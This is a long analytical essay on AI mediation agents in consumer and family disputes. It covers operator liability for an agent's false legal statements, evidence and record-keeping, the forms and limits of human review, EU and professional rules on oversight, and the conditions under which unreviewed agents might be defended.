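American law has a similar limit. Nippon invokes product liability to argue that OpenAI must answer for its tool, but many American courts don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as Nippon's legal bills.

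### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame at all. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Applied to Jane's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harmful statement only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled the words the agent wrote to Jane.
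3. Nobody could have foreseen those words.
4. So nobody is to blame for them.

OpenAI's defence in the Nippon case, that ChatGPT can't know or intend anything, resembles the middle of this argument. It may defeat a legal claim that requires intent, but it doesn't show that the people who built or deployed the system took enough care.

Premise 2 is true of the exact words but misleading about how much control the operator had. The operator decided whether the agent could discuss liability, which legal texts it received, and whether anyone would read its messages. It could have prevented the sentence even though it did not write it, much as the company in the Hamm case could have filtered out the word for "specialist".

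Premise 3 has the same weakness. An operator can predict that some parties will read false statements, even though nobody could have predicted that Jane would read that particular sentence on that day. If an agent misstates the law in 2% of disputes, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in 246 disputes is 0.98^246, or about 0.7%. The operator can therefore be more than 99% sure that the agent will mislead someone.

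The operator therefore has to answer for choosing to deploy the agent without review. California's AB 316 similarly stops defendants from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy.

But this reply has limits, because foreseeable harm isn't always blameworthy. A car maker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes, and it isn't to blame for every death. People are to blame for foreseeable harm when they fail to take reasonable precautions or take a risk that the benefits don't justify. If the marketplace tested its agent thoroughly, corrected every error it found, and served people who would otherwise have had no help, it may have done nothing wrong even though the agent misled Jane. That would leave a real gap in responsibility, but so do the honest mistakes of human mediators who take proper care.

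A more common difficulty may be that several organisations each had some control. The developer can say that the operator should have tested the model for disputes, the operator can say that it relied on a leading developer, and the referring court can say that it relied on the operator. Each may be partly right, but Jane shouldn't have to work out how to divide the blame before she can recover $250. The operator could compensate her and then use its contracts to recover a share from the others. This would be fair even if the operator wasn't to blame, because it profits from the service and can include the cost of errors in its price.

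### What Jane would need to prove

Suppose Jane sues the marketplace for carelessly giving her false information. She would need different records for each part of the claim.

| What she has to show | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the statement | The full conversation, with times | The operator, and Jane if she saved a copy |
| It was false for her purchase | The law on that date, the order and the shipping terms | Public sources, John and Jane |
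| She relied on it | Her offers before and after the message | The operator, and Jane if she saved a copy |
| It cost her money | The settlement, the receipt and evidence that her claim was strong | Jane |
| The operator was careless | Test results, earlier complaints, the prompt and its history | The operator |

The timing of the messages can be good evidence of reliance. If Jane asked for $300 all week and offered to take $50 four minutes after reading the false statement, the statement probably changed her mind. If she had already come down to $60 before reading it, it is much harder to blame the agent.

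Jane can't prove what the agent wrote by asking it the same question again, because models can answer differently each time and the operator may have changed the model or prompt since. A saved version of the original system would still help show whether the operator should have caught the problem. Even brief testing should have revealed a false statement that the system repeats in 15 of 20 runs, but a careful operator could easily have missed one that appears once in 1,000 runs.

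The records that show carelessness are the hardest for Jane to get, because they concern other people's disputes and the operator's internal work. Ten earlier complaints about the same false rule would help her far more than her own transcript, since they would show that the operator had reason to fix it. The order against DoNotPay is a useful model because it requires the company to keep consumer complaints and any tests that call its advertising claims into question, as well as the evidence that supports those claims.

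An operator could give both parties a copy of the shared chat when the dispute ends and keep the technical records until the deadline for suing has passed. For private sessions, it could give each party only their own conversation and store a sealed copy to open only under a court order. Jane would then have her evidence without John learning what she said in confidence. If the operator deletes the records after she complains, many courts can penalise it or assume that the missing records would have helped her.

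## What human review adds and where the law requires it

An operator that is responsible for its agent's messages can have a person check them. How much this protects Jane depends on when the person reads a message and how well people notice a machine's mistakes.

### Five ways to involve a person

| Form of review | When a person reads the message | What it can stop in time | What gets through |
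|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every message | Before the parties do | Any error the reviewer recognises | False rules the reviewer also believes, and many omissions |
| Approving flagged messages | Before the parties do, if software flags the message | Errors of a kind the software looks for, such as a wrong deadline | Errors in messages without a flag |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Seconds or minutes after the parties do | One-sided questions or growing pressure | A false statement that a party acts on at once |
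| Sampling afterwards | Days or weeks later | The same error in later disputes | Rare errors, and the harm already done |
| Review on a party's request | After a party complains | A bad outcome that is still reversible | Errors that no party notices |

Only approval takes place before a party reads the message, so an agent that people merely monitor is still autonomous.

A second model used to flag drafts for review tends to make the same legal errors as the first, so it may miss the most convincing false statements. A fixed rule avoids this problem. If LLMediator had held back every draft containing the word "responsibility", a mediator would have seen both of GPT-4's doubtful sentences about the camera, the one on packaging and the one on the postal service. But no such rule can flag a deadline that the message leaves out.

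An employee who watches a chat live can notice that the agent has asked Jane for evidence six times and has never asked John. This pattern is easy to miss for an employee who approves one message at a time. Live monitoring gives less protection against a single false sentence, because Jane may accept an offer before the employee has finished reading.

Sampling works best on errors that recur. Suppose an operator reads a random 5% of its disputes. A false rule that the agent repeats in 40 disputes has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample, while a false statement made in one dispute has a 5% chance. If the operator does find the repeated error, some or all of the 40 misled parties may already have settled.

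Review on request costs the least because most parties never ask for it. But it depends on a request from the person least likely to know that something went wrong. If the agent has wrongly convinced a party that she has no claim, she has no reason to ask for review.

### How well people check a machine's work

All of this assumes that a person who reads a false statement will notice it, and court filings give some reason to doubt that. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that courts have seen more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, even though lawyers are responsible for what they file. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had policies on AI, but an error still got through, according to an opinion piece in The News. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish case in which an enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed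 documents.

These cases show that review can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers catch. Williams analysed the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI and found that they call for evidence that doesn't exist, such as error rates for legal tools.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative evidence from a controlled trial. It covers Los Angeles cases in which a company that had bought a debt asked for a default judgment, a ruling a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within the time limit. For each requirement, the assistant recommends an answer and links to the supporting lines in the case file.

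Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who had the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those who did not, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

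The accuracy rates suggest a more modest benefit from review. Across the seven requirements, they imply a total of about 0.81 mistakes per case for students alone, 0.51 for the assistant alone and 0.44 for students with the assistant. Having a student check the assistant therefore reduced the number of mistakes by only about a seventh, and the gain over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

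The trial probably shows review under better conditions than a mediation platform would offer. The students had a checklist and could verify each recommendation against a highlighted line. If a draft tells Jane that the postal service is now responsible, the reviewer has no such line and would have to research the law. But the students were new to the task, and an experienced mediator might overrule the machine less often when it is right.

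People also make mistakes when they work without a machine's draft. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The researchers estimate that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. An operator that gives its reviewers as little time per dispute should expect them to miss problems too.

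### When reviewers trust the draft too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The evidence that it affects legal professionals is mixed. A survey of the research, *Man and machine* (2026), finds no sign of over-reliance in studies of judges who received computer-generated risk scores. In one of them, the scores' influence on judges declined over time. These findings may not apply to mediators who review finished messages. A judge who disagrees with a score can set it aside and reason as usual, but a mediator has to find a fault in the message before she has a reason to write her own.

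Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. Lawyers Weekly reports a study in which time pressure tripled the likelihood that people would accept an AI's output without thinking it through. Reviewers may face this pressure in live chat, with both parties waiting for them.

Medicine offers closer parallels, because doctors already edit machine-written notes and messages. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90% and far more than the students achieved. A likely reason is that a doctor usually knows what happened in the consultation. A mediator reviewing a draft knows what the parties wrote, but not how John packed the camera or, in many cases, the law that applies to the sale.

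The same review warns that doctors, too, find omissions harder to spot than errors. Reviewers' experience also seems to matter. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a model recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted the entry, and the least experienced left it in. One invented entry and six doctors are too few to estimate a rate, but an operator that hires inexperienced reviewers to save money may catch fewer such errors.

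Reviewers can also approve a message that contains no error when another message would have helped more. Westermann and colleagues worry that LLMediator's drafts could anchor the mediator to one type of message, and that she might come to rely on them to understand what the parties wrote. For example, a mediator who starts from GPT-4's draft about the postal service may correct its wording and never think of asking John how he packed the camera. A Thomson Reuters commentary similarly argues that when lawyers accept an AI's first draft, they have already made the most consequential decision of a project.

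The mediator can take a simple precaution by choosing the type of intervention before she sees any draft, as the human mediators did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But this takes more of her time, and saving time is the main reason to give her a draft.

Westermann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether reviewing a draft is faster than writing a message. Doctors' experience since then is not encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

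### When approval is worth its cost

Approving a message pays when

*p* × *r* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the rate of serious errors, *r* is the share of them that the reviewer catches, *h* is the loss that an uncaught error causes, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one message.

Suppose 1% of messages contain a serious error, the reviewer catches half of these, and each review takes one minute and costs $2, at $120 an hour. Review then breaks even when an error would cost a party $400. If an error would cost a party $20,000, as it might in a dispute over a house repair, reviewing each message is worth $100. If it would cost Jane $250, reviewing each message is worth $1.25, less than the $2 it costs.

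The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | *p* | *r* | *c* | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | $2 | $400 |
| The reviewer reads only flagged messages, which contain more errors | 6% | 50% | $2 | $67 |
| Each review takes four and a half minutes | 1% | 50% | $9 | $1,800 |
| The reviewer's own mistakes cancel most of the benefit | 1% | 14% | $2 | $1,429 |

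The 6% assumes that software flags one message in ten and that those messages contain 60% of the errors. Reviewing only the flagged messages would be worthwhile even in Jane's camera dispute, but the reviewer would catch 30% of all errors instead of 50%, because the other messages would reach the parties unreviewed. The four and a half minutes are the average time doctors needed to edit a draft note in simulations, and the 14% is the net benefit in the Los Angeles trial, so neither figure comes from mediation.

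The rule does not account for the operator paying for the review while Jane bears the $250 loss. If only one misled party in twenty recovers its loss from the operator, an operator that considers only its own costs would not review messages until an error cost the party $8,000. For errors that cost a party between $400 and $8,000, review would save the parties and the operator more in total than it costs, but the operator would have no financial reason to provide it.

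It also counts every dollar Jane loses as a loss to society, although part of that money usually goes to John. An economist who cared only about total wealth would therefore value review less. Someone who thinks Jane should get what the law gives her would count the whole $250, which seems the better approach for a service that promises to be neutral.

Two further omissions understate the value of review. Catching an error can lead the operator to correct the prompt or the legal sources, which protects parties in later disputes. Review can also prevent harms that are hard to value in money, such as a tenant's loss of trust in the court that recommended the agent.

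Finally, *r* may fall as the agent improves. A reviewer who has approved 500 good messages in a row may no longer read as closely as one who finds a mistake in every tenth message. An operator can test for this by adding drafts with known errors to the reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches, which would also provide the figure for *r* that the rule requires.

### Two arbitrators with a person at the end

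Some arbitration services already use AI to analyse a dispute and have a person check the ruling, called an award.

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, offer an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. It is available for cases begun after 3 November 2025, notes Gowling WLG, and both sides must opt in. As described in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

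1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The system summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The system produces a summary of the whole case with a timeline, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator edits the system's list of key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of each one.
4. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

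The checks in the first three steps can stop an error before the system builds on it. If the system misreads a payment date, the party who paid has a chance to notice before the legal analysis begins. An arbitrator who received only the finished award might never question the date.

The parties don't see the system's legal analysis or draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The association could address the suspicion of rubber-stamping by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome.

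The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports savings in early testing of at least 35% in cost and 20 to 25% in time. The savings presumably come partly from arbitrators reading summaries instead of the whole file. Working from summaries could also lead arbitrators to rely too much on the AI. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that critics have raised concerns about such over-reliance. It also reports a limit of $25,000 per claim and notes that no court had yet ruled on whether awards made this way are enforceable.

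ADR Chambers, a Canadian dispute resolution company, launched aiADR for small disputes in August 2026. According to ADR Chambers (2026), the AI identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the award "to confirm that the reasoning is sound" before the company releases it. The parties pay a fixed fee, and the process takes less than two months.

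Checking that the reasoning is sound is a narrower task than deciding the case. An award can be well reasoned but rest on a fact that the AI got wrong, and the arbitrator will notice the error only if she also reads the evidence. The announcement doesn't specify whether she does. The company's president says his team taught the system "how not to hallucinate", but the announcement includes no test results to support this.

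### Why an award is easier to check than a chat

An arbitrator reviews a single document, the award, when the evidence is complete. A mediating agent may send eight messages in a dispute, and a reviewer has to decide on each one while the parties are still adding facts. If she handles twenty disputes at once, she also has to remind herself what the dispute is about each time she reviews a message.

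When an award gives reasons, an arbitrator who doubts a conclusion can trace it to a contract clause or an invoice. A mediator's message is harder to check because it is usually a few sentences long and gives no sources, and because its effect depends on timing and tone. "Would you consider $150?" is harmless at the start of a negotiation but may be improper pressure on a party who has just refused $150 twice.

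An arbitrator can also spend another day on a doubtful award without changing what the parties know or want. Delay can matter more in a live conversation, where the parties may have moved on before the reviewer approves a reply. But many disputes don't happen live, and on a platform like PARLe an hour's wait would do little harm.

An error that the arbitrator misses in an award can do more damage than one in a proposal, because the losing party can't refuse the award as Jane could refuse a proposal. The better conditions for checking an award are therefore a reason to expect more from the person who signs it, but they don't show that chat messages need less checking.

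### The EU AI Act and a mediator that decides nothing

European Union law has the most detailed rules on human oversight of AI. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists which uses qualify. One entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration and mediation.

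An AI system that drafts arbitration awards fits this description well. It is less clear whether an agent that only mediates does. A recital refers to dispute resolution bodies whose proceedings have outcomes with legal effects for the parties. A signed settlement has legal effects, but they come from the parties' own agreement, and a mediator who only asks questions doesn't apply the law.

Whether an agent falls within the list probably depends on what it is meant to do. If a mediation service designs its agent to tell the parties how a court would divide the loss, the agent applies the law to their case, much as a judge's assistant would. There is a good argument that an agent that collects proposals and suggests compromises falls outside the list. A shop's complaint bot probably falls outside too, because it bargains for the shop and doesn't resolve the dispute as a neutral.

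Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. As *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes, the article also explicitly addresses automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

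None of this requires a person to approve every message. The act requires oversight that matches the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. Live monitoring with a stop button might be enough for a small refund dispute, but it would be harder to defend where a party can lose a home within minutes of reading a false statement.

As of December 2026, the oversight duty doesn't yet apply. The EU postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. Until then, an operator can run even a high-risk mediating agent without meeting Article 14, though contract, consumer and data protection law still apply.

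Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Cursor's support bot "Sam" would have been hard to reconcile with it. But the rule requires disclosing only that the agent is an AI. An operator can comply by labeling the agent "AI mediator", even if Jane assumes that an employee checks the messages.

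### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

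A proposal from a mediating agent is normally not such a decision, because nothing happens unless Jane accepts it. The article is more relevant to an agent that can act alone, for example by rejecting a refund, closing a complaint as out of time or reporting an unpaid debt. Even then, a court might not consider the loss of a $300 refund significant enough.

An agent's output can fall under the EU rule on automated decisions even if it is called a "recommendation". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if a marketplace always pays the refund its agent recommends, the recommendation may count as an automated decision.

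Adding an employee who approves everything doesn't avoid the rule either. According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who has four seconds per case, or who isn't allowed to overrule the software, would not meet that standard.

### The right to a human review in consumer disputes

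The EU has a more specific rule for consumer disputes in *Directive (EU) 2025/2647*, which revises the law on bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance. The parties have the right to ask a person at the body to review the outcome, and the body must tell them so. The reviewer must have the expertise, independence and impartiality that the law requires of people who handle such disputes.

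Member states must apply these rules from 20 September 2028, so they give Jane no rights in 2026.

The directive covers bodies that only bring the parties together, and bodies that propose or impose a solution. But it isn't obvious that a mediating agent takes part in a "decision-making process". A recital defines this as actions that influence the decisions on whether to take the case and on its outcome, and excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. An agent that accepts or rejects complaints clearly qualifies. An agent that proposes $150 to John and Jane also influences the outcome, although they make the final decision. The definition seems broad enough to include such an agent, but national courts could read it more narrowly.

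It is also unclear what reviewing the outcome would achieve in mediation. A person can replace an automated ruling with a better one, but a settlement is a contract. If Jane has signed one for $50, the reviewer may find that the agent misled her, yet the directive doesn't give the reviewer power to cancel it. The right to review would be more useful if she could exercise it before signing.

Many disputes fall outside the directive. It doesn't apply if John is a private seller, and it doesn't cover a shop's own complaint system or direct negotiation between a shop and its customer. It covers a marketplace's chat only if a recognised dispute resolution body runs the procedure.

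### What professional bodies expect

Arbitration bodies agree that a person must make the decision. Under a 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, an international professional body, arbitrators may use AI but should not hand over their power to decide, and they remain responsible for the whole award. The American Arbitration Association says of its own AI product that the human arbitrator must find and correct any deficiencies before issuing the award. The Irish Judicial Council's guidelines also caution judges against relying on AI tools for legal analysis, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*.

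This principle is hard to transfer to mediation, where the parties decide whether the mediator is a person or a machine. An operator could truthfully claim that humans decide every case its agent handles, since the parties, John and Jane, are human. But when the agent is unsupervised, no person judges what the parties should read before they decide.

The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American organisations adopted in 2005, require a mediator to be competent and impartial and to protect the parties' freedom to make their own choices. But they address human mediators and predate language models, so they offer no guidance on whether someone must read an agent's messages.

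The most relevant text is a set of standards for online dispute resolution that the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution published in 2022. The standards apply to platforms as well as people. They call for platforms that outsiders can audit and for human oversight of outcomes and of how much control the AI has. They don't require a person to approve each message. They are also voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless a court, a customer or a contract requires compliance.

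## When leaving out human review can be defended

An operator can often leave out human review without breaking any law, so it has to decide for itself whether doing so is right. The argument in favor is strongest for small disputes about money:

1. Many small disputes get no mediator, because a mediator costs more than the claim can bear.
2. An agent leaves the parties to these disputes better off, on average, than they would be without it.
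3. The parties can ignore the agent, because it has no power to decide anything.
4. They agreed to use it.
5. Its errors cost little, and the parties can undo them.
6. An operator may offer a service that makes people better off, that they chose, and whose errors are small and reversible.
7. So an operator may offer the agent in these disputes without human review.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is true of some disputes and false of others.

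### Help that parties already have

It is hard to dispute that human review can cost too much for the smallest claims. On Concorda, a Swiss arbitration platform, AI prepares the file and a human arbitrator decides the case. The minimum fee is 500 francs, according to Blick's *Deux élus lancent une plateforme d’arbitrage assistée par IA*, and the basic fee for an 8,000-franc dispute is 640 francs, or 8% of the claim. For a lost parcel worth 60 francs, the minimum fee would be more than eight times what the buyer could win.

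A party without a mediator may still be able to call a consumer help line, ask her bank to reverse the payment, or go to small-claims court. Suppose 100 buyers each have a good claim for $300. Without an agent, 80 give up and 20 go to court and get $200 each after costs, for a total of $4,000. With an agent, all 100 settle for $100 each, for a total of $10,000. The buyers as a group do much better, but the 20 who would have gone to court each get $100 less. If more than half of the buyers would have gone to court, the agent would leave the group worse off.

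An operator can test this by offering the agent to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing what each half has recovered six months later.

Supporters of the agent can reply that the alternatives also mislead people. Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* describes how parents without lawyers already turn to chatbots. In one English appeal, a mother relied on an AI-generated argument that cited nonexistent cases. Lord Justice Baker found it "entirely understandable" that people in her position use AI. Others accept bad settlements without any AI involvement. Mail & Guardian's *Can AI make divorce less painful?* (2026), an opinion piece on divorce in South Africa, points out that some spouses sign whatever is in front of them because they can't afford to argue any longer.

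This reply shows that the alternative is often poor, but not that the agent is better. In Hale and Gratch's live test, adding an AI mediator did not significantly reduce how often disputes failed. Westermann and colleagues write that autonomous mediation could contribute significantly to society if it turns out to increase settlements. Even an increase would not establish the second premise, because the extra settlements might be bad ones.

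### Ignoring a persuasive neutral

People sometimes turn mediators down. In one of Hale and Gratch's disputes, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey. The seller said this would be fine but refused to negotiate further after one more message from the buyer, and the dispute ended without a deal. Nearly half of the disputes with an AI mediator also ended without a deal, so the AI didn't overpower the sellers.

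But turning down a proposal is easier than doubting a statement of law. People who chatted with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuader could hardly tell its false claims from its true ones. The third premise therefore holds fairly well for an agent that asks questions and collects offers, but badly for one that comments on the law. An operator can make the premise hold better by limiting what the agent writes about.

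### Consent in a standard clause

Some parties agree to an AI mediator before any dispute arises, as founders do when they sign a startup contract that names Adri as the default mediator. They don't yet know what a dispute would be about, how much they could lose, or whether anyone will read the agent's messages before they do.

The best defense is that agreeing to mediation commits the parties to very little. They can join the chat and leave if they dislike it, so minimal consent may be enough to start. This defense holds only if they can leave without penalty. If the contract requires mediation before arbitration, a party who refuses to take part may face delay or an accusation of breach.

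A party needs to be much better informed to consent to a settlement than to a conversation. Before relying on the agent, she needs to know that an AI writes the messages, that nobody checks them first, what the operator does with her text, and what other options she has. The operator can explain all this on one screen when the dispute arises and ask her to confirm. Timing also matters under EU law, where a consumer's agreement to out-of-court dispute resolution doesn't bind her if she made it before the dispute and it would take away her right to sue.

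An operator can also make consent worthless by offering an unattractive alternative. If Jane can get an answer from the agent now or from a person in four months, choosing the agent is weak evidence that she trusts it.

Informed consent has limits too. A party who accepts that an agent will sometimes be wrong hasn't excused the operator from testing it. Parents who agree to use an agent can't give that consent for their children, who have to live with the result.

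### Errors that a signature makes final

The fifth premise is false by default because courts rarely reopen a signed settlement over a mistake about the law. But an operator can make it closer to true by including in the settlement a cooling-off period during which either party can withdraw.

Under American employment law, a worker aged 40 or over who signs a severance agreement giving up age-discrimination claims has seven days to revoke it. A similar rule for AI-led settlements would give Jane time to show the terms to a friend or call the consumer agency.

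During the cooling-off period, John can't be sure that the dispute is over, and Jane could threaten to withdraw unless she gets more. The operator can limit this by holding the payment until the period ends and by making any withdrawal cancel the whole deal. A harder problem is that the period helps only a party who discovers the error in time. If the agent told Jane that buyers have no rights, she may be satisfied with $50 and let the week pass without checking. The settlement page should therefore name a free source other than the agent where parties can check their rights.

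### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

One defense is that an agent narrows the gap between richer parties, who already get a person, and poorer ones, who often get nobody. This responds to the objection that it may be unfair for poorer parties to get a machine while richer ones get a person, even if the agent makes everyone better off.

That reply holds only where no person would otherwise do the agent's job. It would fail on PARLe, where consumers already get a human mediator for free. Over time, a government that has a cheap agent may also find it easier to cut the budget for mediators.

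Operators usually decide which disputes get human review by the amount of money involved. This seems fairer than deciding by income, because a rich buyer's lost parcel also goes to an AI agent. But the amount can be a poor guide to what a party stands to lose. Many courts would treat $2,400 in rent arrears as a small claim, yet the tenant may lose her home over it. A fairer system would reserve human review for the parties with the most to lose, whatever the size of the claim.

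### The comparison the argument leaves out

In this argument, the alternative to an unreviewed agent is no help at all, but the operator could also use the same agent with a human reviewer.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the break-even rule, reviewing a dispute with eight messages would cost and save the following:

| | Error costs the party $60 | Error costs the party $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
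| Average loss per dispute without review | $4.80 | $400 |
| Average loss that review prevents | $2.40 | $200 |
| Cost of review | $16 | $16 |

For the $60 dispute, human review costs several times what it saves, and charging for it might end the service. For the $5,000 dispute, leaving out review saves the operator $16 but costs the party $200 on average. The operator can't defend this by saying the party would otherwise have had no mediator, since it could have given her a much safer one for $16.

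So the sixth premise allows too much. An operator may offer an imperfect service to people who would otherwise have none, but it shouldn't leave out a safeguard that costs far less than the harm it prevents.

### Where judges, mediators and reformers draw the line

Westermann and colleagues support letting AI message the parties without human review only after considerable study. They suggest having experienced mediators judge the messages, students play the parties, and researchers look for bias. Later experiments mostly compared AI mediators with novices, so experienced mediators have still done little of the proposed testing.

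In *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* (National Magazine, August 2026), Jason Ward calls on Canada to build a free, mandatory AI mediation system for separating couples. Each spouse would first complete a sworn intake alone, with safety screening. The system would then record what they agree on. For each remaining issue, it would give the law and the outcome a court could realistically reach, showing both spouses the same figure. If they settled, it would draft the separation agreement.

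In this plan, a judge decides when the AI step applies and takes urgent cases directly. A human supervisor "watches for trouble", and either spouse can hire a lawyer to review every proposal. If mediation fails, a judge receives the record and finishes the case. But Ward doesn't mention anyone approving the system's messages before the spouses read them. His system is therefore an autonomous agent with live monitoring, and it would predict what a court would do, which is the kind of statement that most needs checking.

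Ward addresses hallucination with a closed collection of verified legal texts and a source for every claim, but the system could still misread those texts. The optional lawyer is a safeguard for those who can pay. Ward writes that, by some counts, as many as 80% of people in Canadian family cases have no lawyer, so his single public system could end up with two tiers. The judge's access to the record is another weakness, because a parent may hesitate to offer a concession that the judge could later read.

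More supervision might be affordable. Canadian courts had more than 278,500 active family cases last year. If a supervisor spent one hour on each case, Canada would need about 170 full-time supervisors.

India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, would keep a person in charge of mediation. Choudhury's *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* (2026) reports a June speech in London in which Kant accepted AI for analysing data and identifying issues but not as a substitute for a mediator, who needs both "mind" and "heart". In July he welcomed online mediation as a way to reach remote places but said trained mediators should predominantly conduct it, according to Daily Excelsior's *CJI Surya Kant cautions against leaving online mediation entirely to AI* (2026). The word "predominantly" seems to allow some mediation by machine in minor disputes, though Kant didn't say so.

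Kant would let AI predict the result of a lawsuit but not whether a mediation will succeed, because that requires reading human behavior. For a party without a lawyer, the lawsuit prediction is probably riskier. If it is wrong, it can make her give up a good claim, while a wrong prediction that the talks will fail may produce an unnecessary message. Kant's view makes more sense if a mediator is present to question the prediction, as he seems to imagine. India's draft rules on AI in courts are also cautious about judging people, and bar AI from assessing a witness's credibility or a defendant's eligibility for bail, Kant said in a later speech covered by Business Standard's *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience*.

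Many mediators agree with him that AI should only assist. Nick Chan, in The Standard, wants technology to be an "amplifier" for mediators. Mary-Anne Popescu, who heads the Ontario Association for Family Mediation, accepts AI for scheduling, summaries and first drafts. In AFCC Ontario's *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist*, she warns that clients already arrive with polished ChatGPT parenting plans based on outdated law. Family Law reports a similar warning in England in *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*. In *The benefits of AI in family law online dispute resolution*, Brett Carlson, an accredited family mediator, is more enthusiastic about efficiency and access, but he too treats AI as a tool for parties and neutrals to use with care.

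Mediators have a financial interest in human mediation, just as vendors have one in AI, so mediators' authority is not enough to support their arguments. The argument for human mediators based on empathy and apology is stronger for some disputes than for others. Parents who must share care of a child for ten years need more from a mediator than a buyer and seller who will never meet do. Hale and Gratch report that sellers in the jersey role-play gave an average of only 15 of their 100 points to receiving an apology and 39 to avoiding a refund. An agent can also suggest that one party apologize to the other, and the apology would still come from a person.

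### Nine conditions

The objections lead to conditions under which an operator can defend leaving out review.

| Condition | Risk it answers | Can an outsider check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are low and the outcome is reversible | A loss that money can't repair | Partly: the sum is visible, but not what it means to the party |
| The agent states the law only from checked texts and gives no other legal evaluation | Misstatement of law | Partly: a lawyer can check the texts, but only testing shows what the agent does with them |
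| Each party learns that an AI writes the messages and that nobody reviews them | Misplaced trust | Yes, by opening the chat |
| Each party agrees once the dispute exists and can leave without penalty | Thin consent and pressure to settle | Partly: the terms are visible, but only a survey shows whether parties understood them |
| A person takes over at signs of violence, threats or confusion | Danger that the agent can't judge | Partly: test messages show whether handover works, but not how many real signs the agent misses |
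| No settlement binds until a cooling-off period ends | An error that a signature makes final | Yes, in the settlement terms |
| The operator keeps complete logs and gives parties their own copies | Errors that nobody can prove | Partly: parties can check their copies, but the technical records need an audit |
| A named operator accepts liability and carries insurance | Losses that nobody repays | Yes, from the terms and the insurance certificate |
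| The operator measures error rates before and after launch | Frequent, new or one-sided errors | Only if the operator publishes its results or lets an auditor in |

An agent's behavior is harder to verify than the promises in a contract. A company could meet every condition that an outsider can easily check and still run an agent that often misstates the law. Publishing error rates is therefore the first condition to insist on, because without it the parties have to trust the operator about whatever they can't check.

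The operator should set the acceptable error rate before it sees the results. For example, it could promise to suspend the agent if lawyers find a serious error in more than 2% of a random sample of disputes. The operator has to keep sampling after launch because the model, the law and the users all change. It should also record which side each error hurts. Ward proposes breaking down the public audits of his system by gender, income and region, which is a good idea for any agent that handles enough disputes.

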